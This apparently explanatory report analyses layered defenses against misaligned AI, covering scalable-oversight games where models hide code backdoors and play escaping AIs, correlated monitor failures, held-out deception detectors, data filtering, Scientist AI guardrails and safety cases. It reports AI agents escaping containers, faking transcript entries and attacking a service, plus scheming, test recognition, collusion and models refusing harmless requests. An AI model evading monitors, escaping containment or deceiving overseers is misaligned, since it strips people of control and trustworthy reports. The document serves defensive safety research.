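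Others in the discussion reply that a very capable system would avoid acting early because it would be a poor strategy. Some suggest that misaligned models might share an aim and be willing to wait for each other. But one of them concedes that a system with a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful systems with other aims to replace it. Such an attempt would give developers the warning they need.

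As the capability gap between a system and its overseers grows, developers have to rely more on lessons from weaker systems. The participants disagree about how far those lessons carry over. One notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions does not by itself make failure likely. Another responds that however much developers improve their monitoring, its final test comes only when a system can take over. Fixing the failures developers can see may also leave the ones they can't, as happens when they train against a monitor.

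### AI on the defenders' side

Aligned AI systems could help human overseers defend against a misaligned superhuman one. Barak argues that the harm a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today other countries can contain it. Similarly, if most superintelligent systems are aligned, they could detect and resist the ones that are not. Barak proposes that developers always devote a large enough share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and other protections.

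He accepts that a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed. His argument therefore depends on there being several powerful systems, most of them working for the defenders. This becomes harder to verify as AI grows more capable than people, because people would need to know that their AI defenders were trustworthy without being able to check their work. If the defenders came from the same training process as the attacker, they might share its flaws or cooperate with it.

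Attackers may have other advantages. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that AI defenders have to obey the law while attackers don't, and that an attacker may need to win in only one area, if that is enough for a takeover. It finds that the balance between offense and defense differs by area and is uncertain overall. It still considers a multi-layered defense the most promising approach, partly because no single defense covers every area.

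With AI defenders, the capability gap that matters is between the most capable system and the best AI that people can trust, which is smaller than the gap between that system and people. How well oversight works across this smaller gap is partly an empirical question.

### Four games of oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the abilities of the two sides. They treated it as a game between a Guard, which tries to maintain control, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Language models of different abilities played both roles in four games:

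- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret Mafia member through discussion and voting, while the Mafia member eliminates a player each night. The villagers are the Guards.
- In Debate, two models argue for three rounds, and a third model judges who is right without seeing the source material. The judge is the Guard.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still has to pass its original tests, and the Guard inspects the program.
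- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months. The Guard plays the company's monitor, and another model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

Engels and colleagues scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If a Guard has a rating of *G* in a game and a Houdini has a rating of *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

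1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equally rated players each win half the time, while a Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins about 9 percent of the time. Each model had one rating as Guard and another as Houdini. Engels and colleagues measured the models' general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models.

They then used the relationship between general ability and skill at each game to estimate how well oversight would work across a 400-point gap in general ability. In the table, "gains more" means skill in that role rises faster with general ability.

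| Game | Which side gains more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap widened. In Debate and Wargames, however, the Houdini's skill stayed roughly constant as its general ability rose. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at writing working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder for the Guard to detect.

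### Overseeing in steps

The estimates in the table already assume the best strategy for nested scalable oversight, which is Engels and colleagues' formal version of the idea that overseers can use AI too. A trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on.

Small steps can help a lot if a game favors the Guard. Suppose the Guard leads by 800 points in the game when both players have the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating in the game. A Guard that directly oversees a Houdini 1,000 points above it in general ability is then 200 points behind in the game and succeeds 24 percent of the time. If that gap is split into six equal steps, each Guard is about 633 points ahead of the Houdini it oversees and succeeds about 97.5 percent of the time. All six succeed about 86 percent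 of the time.

If the Houdini has the advantage over an equally capable overseer, a single oversight step appears to be best. A chain also fails if any step fails, because a misaligned system that passes one inspection becomes the inspector at the next. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that one overseer misses might also make later overseers worse.

Developers would have to repeat this process for new systems. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring safety by a "control half-life", the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half. The half-life is between six and seven rounds of oversight if each round has a 10 percent chance of an irrecoverable failure, and about 69 rounds if the chance is 1 percent.

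### From chance to threshold

The Elo formula also suggests how a stack of layers might perform as an adversary grows more capable than its overseers, although Engels and colleagues did not test stacks. Suppose each layer is a Guard that catches the adversary with the probability the formula gives, and the layers fail independently. The table shows how often at least one layer would catch the adversary.

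| Adversary's lead in the game (Elo points) | One layer | Five layers | Twenty layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% | 99.9999% |
| 400 | 9% | 38% | 85% |
| 800 | 1% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

When the adversary has little or no capability lead over its overseers, the layers behave as the optimistic chance model predicts, and several weak layers make a strong stack. When the lead is large, the results are much closer to the threshold model. Twenty layers are still about twenty times as likely as one to catch the adversary, but together they nearly always miss it. Correlated failures would make the results worse.

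How much greater capability helps a system against its overseers depends on the safeguards it faces, and developers have some control over those. In some games, greater intelligence eventually stops helping. Two superintelligent players of tic-tac-toe would always draw, just as two competent people would. Engels and colleagues found a similar plateau in a simple counting game, where models stopped improving once they had found the best strategy. Intelligence may likewise help a system less against random checks or confinement to a machine with no outside connection than in a conversation with a human reviewer. But real safeguards are rarely as simple as tic-tac-toe, and a more capable system might find moves that the designers did not know were possible.

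### What the games leave out

The four games are much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to act as adversaries, so the results don't show whether models would develop such aims themselves. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, while a real attack might spread its code over many files. The debaters always opposed each other, but capable systems might collude against the judge. In Wargames, a model only had to convince the narrator that it had escaped, which is very different from escaping a real computer.

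These simplifications don't all favor the same side. Easy backdoors favored the Guards, but the Guards lacked tools that real developers have, such as network logs and the ability to isolate a system. The Wargames model also didn't have to make a complicated plan work in a real environment, where mistakes could expose it.

It is also unclear how far the trends extend. The study dates from April 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. None of the models it tested was superhuman at most intellectual tasks. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like, so a 400-point gap doesn't correspond to a specific difference in the ability to hack or deceive. The estimates are evidence that oversight gets harder as the capability gap widens, at a rate that depends on the task, but they shouldn't be read as the odds of controlling a superintelligence.

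### Where the disagreement lies

Optimists and pessimists about layering disagree partly about how large the gap will be by the time a failure could be irrecoverable. If trusted AI systems stay close behind the most capable ones, several imperfect layers could provide substantial protection. If a system gets far enough ahead, it may defeat all of them, however many there are. The game results are compatible with both outcomes because they show what happens at a given gap, not how fast the gap will grow.

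They also disagree about whether strong misaligned aims will arise. In the discussion of Barak's non-review, one participant hopes alignment work can eliminate models' tendency to act covertly, and expects that if it fails, the tendency will grow visibly with each generation. A critic replies that current models still refuse harmless requests, lie in their reasoning and delete users' code, and wants developers to reduce the rates of such failures to near zero before they build more capable systems. Another warns that falling rates can look like progress even when the underlying problem remains.

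A system can work against its safeguards without aiming to take over the world. The agents in July 2026 searched for holes in their safeguards because the safeguards kept them from passing a test. Training systems to be persistent could make such searches more common and more skillful, even if no model ever develops a hidden long-term aim. But a system pursuing its current task has little reason to wait for a later generation, so it is more likely to act while some layers can still stop it and people can still learn from the attempt. The pessimistic argument is strongest for a system that is both far more capable than its overseers and patient enough to give no warning.

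## How can layers be made less likely to fail together?

Developers choosing a new layer should measure it on the cases that their existing layers miss. Suppose an AI agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions in a test, and a company's current safeguards stop 950 of them. The company can add one more safeguard and has two candidates. The first is a second AI monitor that catches 95 percent of harmful actions by itself, but it resembles the existing monitor, so it catches only 10 of the 50 actions that now get through. The second is a simple program that compares the agent's account of its work with the network logs. It catches only 40 percent of harmful actions, but its misses are unrelated to those of the other safeguards, so it stops 20 of the 50. Adding the program would therefore let 30 harmful actions through, compared with 40 for the monitor.

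In this example, any independent safeguard that catches more than 20 percent of harmful actions is more useful than the monitor that catches 95 percent. Dung and Mai recommend this rule for choosing between alignment techniques.

The rule is harder to apply outside a test. Developers can plant harmful actions and count how many get past every safeguard, but nobody has a list of the real ones that went unnoticed. The planted actions may also be easier to catch than real ones.

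### Tests and detectors that training never uses

Developers can make layers less likely to fail together by keeping at least one of them out of training. Suppose a company has two deception detectors. During training, it penalizes the model for every answer the first detector flags. It runs the second only on the finished model. If both detectors flag less deception than before, the model has probably become more honest. If the first flags few answers while the second still flags many, the model has probably learned to evade the first.

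Penalties can have this effect, as Christiano warned in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). But a second detector that looks for the same signs as the first may fail when the first does, even if no reward depended on the second.

Developers also have to avoid using such a test to guide development. Suppose a flawed model has a 10 percent chance of passing a held-out test by luck on each try. If the developers adjust the model after each failure and test again, without ever fixing the flaw, the chance that it passes at least once in ten tries is about 65 percent. The test is then no longer independent of training, because the developers have selected the model for passing it.

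A held-out test is most useful when it reveals a failure, but using that result makes the test less useful the next time. This is the main drawback of holding tests out. Developers can look for the cause of the failure, such as a faulty reward, and correct that instead of training on the test. They can also go back to an earlier version of the model, or replace the test with a new one. All of these take longer than retraining the model until it passes.

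Holding out a test does not address evaluation awareness, because a model may recognize a test it has never seen by its similarity to other tests.

### Monitors that make different mistakes

Developers can try to avoid shared blind spots by using another company's monitor with a different training history. Ramez Naam, a technologist who favors wide access to AI, told an interviewer in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that he would like people "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He also said he would reconsider his support for widely distributed AI if he believed a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction, so his proposal does not address the superhuman case.

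The fact that two models come from different companies is only weak evidence that their errors differ, since the leading models share many of their mistakes. Developers can check for shared errors by running several candidate monitors on the same harmful transcripts, then choosing a combination in which few transcripts are missed by every monitor.

Giving the monitors different information may help more. When some of OpenAI's agents faked transcript entries in July 2026, any monitor that relied on those transcripts, whichever company built it, would have read the false commands. A program that read the network traffic might have noticed the real commands.

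A company that uses an outside monitor may have to send confidential code and transcripts to a competitor, or run an openly available model that is less capable than its own and may catch less. It will probably also have more false alarms to deal with.

### Safeguards that act at different points

Layers can also differ in when they act. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep openly available language models from helping people with biological weapons by combining a safeguard applied before training with one applied after it.

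Their first safeguard removed documents on the subject from the training data. In its two-stage version, a keyword filter kept more than 90 percent of the documents without further checks, and a small AI classifier examined the rest. The second safeguard, circuit-breaking, adjusts a trained model so that dangerous text scrambles its activations but harmless text leaves them largely unchanged.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, then attacked them. The models trained on filtered data resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They could still answer questions on it when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it might after a web search. Circuit-breaking usually prevented a model from using such a passage, but retraining quickly undid it, even when the new training text was harmless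 and unrelated to biology.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit-breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on the dangerous subject | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Put the information in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Retrain the model, then put the information in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Models with both safeguards were also more resistant to prompts that contained worked examples and to attacks that manipulated the activations directly. Each safeguard covered the other's weakness, but the last row of the table shows that an attacker could still defeat them one after the other, because nothing stopped the attack between the two steps.

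Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They also tried teaching models false information about the dangerous subject, expecting this to strengthen the filter. It brought no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

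The study was about people misusing a model, so it is only indirect evidence about models that act against their developers. A developer worried about misalignment might filter descriptions of its monitors and tests out of the training data so the model knows less about them. But an agent with web access could look them up, the same weakness the filtered models had.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

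Most AI monitors are language models, trained in much the same way as the models they watch. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero, wants to build a monitor differently. Developers could use his Scientist AI, one of the seven techniques Dung and Mai analyzed, to check the actions of ordinary agents.

The design has two parts. The first generates theories that could explain the available data and gives more weight to those that explain it better. The second uses the weighted theories to answer questions with probabilities. When an agent proposed an action, the guardrail could estimate the risk as:

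probability of harm = sum over all theories of (weight of the theory × probability of harm if the theory is true)

Suppose an agent asks to install an update on a company's servers. One theory, with a weight of 90 percent, is that the update is routine and has a 0.1 percent chance of doing harm. The other, with a weight of 10 percent, is that the update hides a backdoor and has a 30 percent chance of doing harm. The estimated chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1 percent. If the company's limit is 1 percent, the guardrail blocks the update, even though the update is probably routine.

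Scientist AI escapes deceptive alignment only if it has no goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two training choices that should keep goals from arising. First, the system learns to distinguish whether someone made a claim from whether the claim is true, so it can explain what people write without imitating their motives. Second, training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. A predictor rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a prediction that a bank will fail. Scientist AI's rewards would depend only on how well its theories explain the data.

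LawZero also presents a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To do serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in its training would push it toward that. A real training run may not meet the conditions, and then the argument would not apply.

Dung and Mai give several reasons for doubt. Goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, whatever its designers intended. Even a system that only answers questions could manipulate people into giving it more access. They also leave open whether a Scientist AI might collude with the agent it was supposed to check.

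Scientist AI's safety tax depends on how developers use it. A company that replaced its models with a less capable Scientist AI would lose a lot. A company that used it as a guardrail could keep its existing agents, and the tax would be only the expense of the extra system and the loss of any actions it wrongly blocked. However, the guardrail would protect less well if the agent were more capable, because it would have to foresee the effects of actions proposed by that agent. If none of its theories included the way an action does harm, it would underestimate the probability of harm.

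Dung and Mai suggested paying for such research with public money. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the project, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI as still unfinished in November. Its design makes it reasonable to expect independence from ordinary monitors, but nobody can yet measure that independence by running both on the same cases.

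### Layers that do not depend on judging the model

Any guardrail has to recognize a harmful action to stop it, but some other layers work the same way regardless of the model's aims or how well it hides them.

The simplest measure is to limit what the model can reach. In October 2026, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues called for developers to block internet access by default for models capable of hacking (Kervin, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, 2026). With this default, nobody has to decide whether a particular model is trustworthy, but the models can't do tasks that need the internet. Each exception again requires someone to judge whether the model, or a particular use of it, is safe enough.

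Other layers lie outside the developer's control. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg describe three kinds of defense in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from reaching a global scale, and resilience lets humanity survive one that does. Extinction requires all three to fail. If prevention fails in 10 percent of cases, response in half of those, and resilience in a fifth of the cases where both fail, the risk of extinction is 1 percent. Halving any of the three rates halves the total, so a society that has worked on prevention for years may find it easier to improve its response. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three. They also warn of risk factors that weaken these defenses without being catastrophes themselves. A war that ended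 cooperation between governments could be one.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, distinguish four lines of defense:

- Alignment makes the model less likely to attempt harm.
- Control limits what the model can do if alignment fails, through measures such as sandboxes and monitoring.
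- Downstream defenses protect the possible targets. For example, a company might use its own AI to find and stop attacks on its network, as The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) explains.
- Resilience helps critical services recover after a successful attack.

They argue that alignment has received most of the attention and money, and that additional spending would do more good in control. They write that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also want the last two lines of defense, because alignment and control don't help against people who deliberately use AI for harm.

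Unlike Scientist AI, downstream defenses and resilience also help against ordinary criminals, so many organizations have reasons to pay for them even if they doubt that AI will ever act against its developers. A hospital that can work for a week without its network is safer from a rogue agent, a ransomware gang and a careless technician. These layers can still share weaknesses with the others, for example if the hospital defends its network with a model closely related to the attacking one.

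Emergency responses also need preparation. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) called for comprehensive protocols in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the right response depends on whether anything is resisting it. If thousands of trading agents drain a market by accident, an automatic cut-off like those that halt stock exchanges may be enough, because the problem stops once the agents can no longer interact. An AI that is trying to stay out of control will adapt, so governments need to plan a series of increasingly strong measures, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks, data centers and, in the worst case, power supplies.

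Gruetzemacher points out that even after a hostile AI is stopped, dormant copies of it may remain on other devices. If governments restored the networks before finding these copies, they would have to stop the AI again.

### Which layers would still matter against superhuman AI?

Gruetzemacher argues that people don't have to outsmart a superhuman system if their safeguards rest on physical and mathematical limits it cannot get around. A drone's hardware might reject any command that lacks a valid cryptographic signature. Greater intelligence doesn't make a good cryptographic key practical to guess. A power plant might have a physical switch that only a person on the site can operate. In the threshold model, such a safeguard could be stronger than any adversary.

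The limit applies only to the part of the safeguard that rests on mathematics or physics. A system might still steal the key, find a flaw in the hardware that checks it, or persuade the person who controls the switch. Gruetzemacher builds on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the research organization RAND. They want to close enough technical routes that a superintelligent system has to rely on methods with a substantial chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. An attack would still be possible, but defenders would have more chances to notice it.

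Response could also still work, because an AI needs electricity, computers and networks, which people could shut down. But people depend on them too, so a government that expects a shutdown to cut off food and medicine will hesitate to order one, and a fast-moving AI could use the delay. Resilience is a layer of its own, but it would also strengthen response. Stored food, secure medicine supplies and backup power would make a shutdown less deadly, so officials would be more willing to order one in time.

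Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making the outcome less certain. This would deter only an AI that doubted it would win.

Resilience by itself offers much less against a superhuman adversary than against a natural disaster, because a hostile system could attack the recovery. Gruetzemacher accepts that in some scenarios people could never regain control, and he plans only measures to prevent those scenarios.

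Strict access limits and physical cut-offs therefore seem most likely to remain useful, if people build them before a system can interfere. The other outer layers are more useful against weaker systems, whose failed attempts could warn people while there is still time to improve the defenses.

### Compatibility and cost

Developers can't always combine the techniques whose weaknesses differ most. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering all fit the usual sequence of initial training on text and then post-training. This makes them the easiest to combine, but three of the four are also the techniques whose weaknesses overlap most. Debate and iterated amplification assume that the model acquires its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI needs a new design and new training methods.

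Dung and Mai see an opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering, which between them avoid most of the failure modes in their table. But researchers would first need to find out whether debate works in practice, and whether adding a modest amount of it to ordinary training would prevent a model from becoming deceptive early on.

A technique that doesn't fit with the others can still be useful in reserve. Dung and Mai give the example of agents designed not to resist being shut down. If resistance to shutdown became a serious problem under current methods, developers could switch to building these agents. They could switch quickly only if researchers had already developed the method, so someone would have to fund that work before it was needed.

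New layers also take money, computing power and skilled people away from existing ones. Data filtering is much cheaper than OpenAI's monitoring, but the two safeguards stop different kinds of harm, so cost alone can't show which is the better purchase. In the example of the 1,000 harmful actions, the log-checking program stopped 20 of the 50 that got through. If the same engineers could instead improve the existing monitor so that it stopped 25 of those 50, the company would do better to improve the monitor than to add the program.

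Some of the easiest gains may come from using safeguards that already exist, such as those OpenAI was not running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan want investment in research on better control methods, in turning known methods into usable tools, and in changing companies so that their staff use them. They admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

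## Can anyone show that a set of layers is adequate before relying on it?

Developers can currently show that a set of layers is adequate only to a modest standard, and only for systems much like the ones they have tested. Even that requires testing the layers together, because testing each layer separately doesn't measure how often they fail in the same case.

Suppose a developer tests three layers separately and shows that each misses fewer than one harmful action in 100. If the layers fail independently, fewer than one harmful action in a million gets past all three. Without assuming independence, the developer can conclude only that the stack misses fewer than one in 100, the same as a single layer, so the further 10,000-fold reduction depends entirely on that assumption.

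### How many trials does it take?

If a stack fails in a share *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a developer needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

Showing that the failure rate is below one in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials, one in 10,000 takes 30,000, and one in a million takes 3 million. These numbers apply only if the stack never fails during the trials. If it fails once, the developer needs about 4.7/*p* trials, or 47,000 for a rate of one in 10,000. If the developer then repairs the flaw, the earlier trials tested a different stack, so strictly the count should start again.

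In the example above, the developer could test the three layers separately with about 900 trials, but would need 3 million to show the one-in-a-million rate directly. Checking instead that the layers are independent would also take many trials. Two independent layers that each miss one action in 100 will both miss the same action one time in 10,000, and confirming a rate that low takes about 30,000 trials of the two layers together.

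The trials also have to include attempted attacks. A million ordinary programming tasks completed without harm are little evidence that a stack can stop an attack if the agent never attempted one. The attempts have to differ from each other too. If 30,000 trials consist of 100 small variations on each of 300 attack ideas, and only the idea affects the outcome, the developer has effectively run 300 trials. When OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face, it ran one trial of an attack it already understood.

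It is even harder to rule out flaws in a whole model by counting failures. To show that a training method produces a deceptively aligned model less than once in 1,000 runs, a developer would have to train about 3,000 models independently and confirm that none was deceptive. No company trains that many frontier models, and no existing test could reliably detect which ones were deceptive.

The failure rate a stack needs depends on how many harmful attempts it will face. If a developer expects 100 attempts a year and accepts a 1 percent chance that one succeeds, it needs a failure rate of about one in 10,000. With 10,000 attempts a year, it needs one in a million. Good safety training makes attempts rarer, so it makes the other layers easier to validate, provided the developer can show that attempts are rare.

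### What engineers learned about very reliable software

Aviation engineers faced these limits long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers programs such as flight controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that a program meets this requirement would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

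Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether redundant programs could solve the problem. Engineers could measure a moderate failure rate for each program and multiply the rates together, but the result would be valid only if the programs failed independently. The experiments with separately written programs had already cast doubt on that assumption, and Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates. They did not think informal arguments for independence were strong enough to replace experimental evidence.

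*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Stronger confidence requires other evidence, such as how engineers designed the program or how similar programs performed. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not enough for the most demanding uses.

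Neither paper claims that extremely reliable software is impossible. A program may well meet the target even if no one can demonstrate this by testing beforehand. The same could be true of a stack of AI safeguards, but a developer would not know this when deciding whether to rely on it.

Targets for catastrophic AI risk could be just as demanding. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses an illustrative limit of one in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Showing through testing alone that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million years of use without such an event.

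### Why results on today's models may not carry over

Even 3 million trials without a failure would be evidence only about the stack and model tested. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for future ones. A superhuman model would differ in what it can do, how it behaves during tests, and which common causes could defeat its safeguards.

New abilities are hard to predict, even when overall progress is steady. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought. At about 0.76, a model began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking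 results in mathematics.

Pachocki writes that nobody could have been sure in advance that these abilities would appear at those values. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and says "we may not be testing for them today." This is a problem for Google DeepMind's plan, which relies on the assumption that progress will be gradual. A general measure can improve smoothly while a particular ability, perhaps one that defeats a safeguard, appears between one test and the next.

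He also expects models to recognize tests and training more often, and current alignment auditing methods to become less effective. A model that recognized every test could pass 3 million of them and still behave differently in real use.

Greater capability can also make independent layers dependent. In July 2026, some of the agents broke out of their containers and could then fake transcript entries. Trials with a model too weak to break out would not have shown that monitoring depended on isolation.

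Developers can partly make up for this by setting their strongest model against weaker monitors, giving it a full description of the safeguards and instructing it to defeat them. This imitates a capability gap, much as the oversight games of Engels and colleagues did, and it doesn't require the model to have harmful aims of its own. Developers can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI recommends that evaluations match the kinds of work a model does in real use and how long that work takes. But none of these tests can reproduce an ability that no existing model has.

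### How a safety case would argue for a stack

Trials alone can't show that a set of layers is adequate, so developers need a way to combine them with other evidence. They can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Other industries turned to them after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s showed that engineers could follow fixed design rules without thinking comprehensively about safety.

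Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case has to state an objective, such as keeping a risk below some limit, and argue that the system meets it, which a test report or a checklist of good practice need not do. The system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. Ideally, the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and the people who decide whether to use the system receive the case and the review.

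In their own sketch for a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever it tries to do. A developer can no longer argue this for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classed in September 2026 as having critical cybersecurity capabilities. The developer has to argue instead that the model won't use its abilities to do serious harm, or that safeguards will stop it. Buhl and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to provide reliable assurance of this kind.

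A safety case for a stack might look like the one below, for an imaginary company that wants its staff to use an AI programming agent for a year. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over a year and a million tasks, the chance that the agent sends confidential data outside the company is at most about 1 percent |
| Layers | Safety training, an isolated network, and a monitor with staff who can stop the agent |
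| Evidence for training | In 30,000 simulated tasks based on real work, the agent never tried to send data out |
| Evidence for the other layers | Testers told a copy of the agent to make 30,000 varied attempts. Isolation missed 300 of them, and the monitor and staff missed 60 |
| Evidence of independence | No attempt got past both layers. A separate team built the monitor, which reads network records that the agent can't change |
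| Remaining doubt | The agent may have recognized the simulation, real attempts may differ from the planted ones, and one cause might defeat every layer |

The argument applies the 3/*p* rule twice. The simulated tasks show that the agent attempts harm in fewer than one task in 10,000, so a million tasks should include fewer than 100 attempts. The planted attempts show that fewer than one in 10,000 gets past both isolation and the monitor. A hundred attempts, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding, give a total risk of about 1 percent.

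The evidence that isolation and the monitor fail independently is weaker than it looks. If they did, the test would have produced only 0.6 joint failures on average, so finding none is unsurprising. Multiplying their separate miss rates would give a joint miss rate of one in 50,000, but the test supports only one in 10,000, so the company is right to use the higher rate.

The calculation also assumes that training and the other layers fail independently. A deceptively aligned agent could behave well in all the simulated tasks and, in real use, attempt harm only when it expected to succeed. If reviewers think there is a 5 percent chance that the agent is like this and can get past both remaining layers, the total risk is about 6 percent and the claim fails. Running a hundred times as many trials of the same kind would lower the total only to about 5 percent. The company would need evidence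 that addresses this possibility directly, such as an examination of the model's internals or a simulation that the agent can't tell from real work.

A developer also has to specify when a safety case stops being valid. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer has to write a new case. In the imaginary company, giving the agent internet access would also require a new case, because it would remove a layer the argument depends on.

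Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that little empirical evidence exists either way. Critics, including Nancy Leveson, have warned that safety cases can give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and review.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On September 28, 2026, after its training pause, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard because complex new behavior emerges at each new level of capability.

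The guidelines cover training, containment, monitoring and incident investigation. Developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, track how often a model recognizes that it is in a test, and set limits beyond which a training run can't proceed, according to The Indian Express. They should also use versions of the model from partway through training to attack their own sandboxes, and test every service the model could access. Such a test might have found the flaws in the software-installation service that the agents used in July.

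Several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that each reviewer should be able to veto the run, and that the executives in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's outputs, for example to train or grade other models. This would help them find a flaw that several layers inherited from the same model.

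Separate vetoes work like redundant layers, since any one reviewer can stop the run. But the reviewers are not independent. They all work for the same company, feel the same commercial pressure and may read the same document, written by the team that wants to proceed. An outside reviewer would share fewer of these weaknesses. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully carrying them out would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

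By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It also evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access at each stage of development. This is the right thing to evaluate because it covers the whole stack.

### The criticism from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In the industries AI researchers borrowed the safety case from, engineers start it at the beginning of development and keep revising it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and the test of firing birds into it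 is only one of many checks.

They also criticize proposals to write separate cases for separate parts of the process, such as a model's initial training. This criticism matters especially for a stack, because common causes of failure often span its parts. Separate cases for training and for monitoring could both look sound even if training had taught the model to hide its cheating from the monitor.

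Some of the faults Feakins and colleagues find are in the arguments themselves. One published template uses only test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, and gives no argument for why those results are sufficient. They warn that a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. They also reject the suggestion that evidence about a company's culture is relevant only for less capable systems, and argue that safe organizations may matter more as systems become more powerful and harder to understand.

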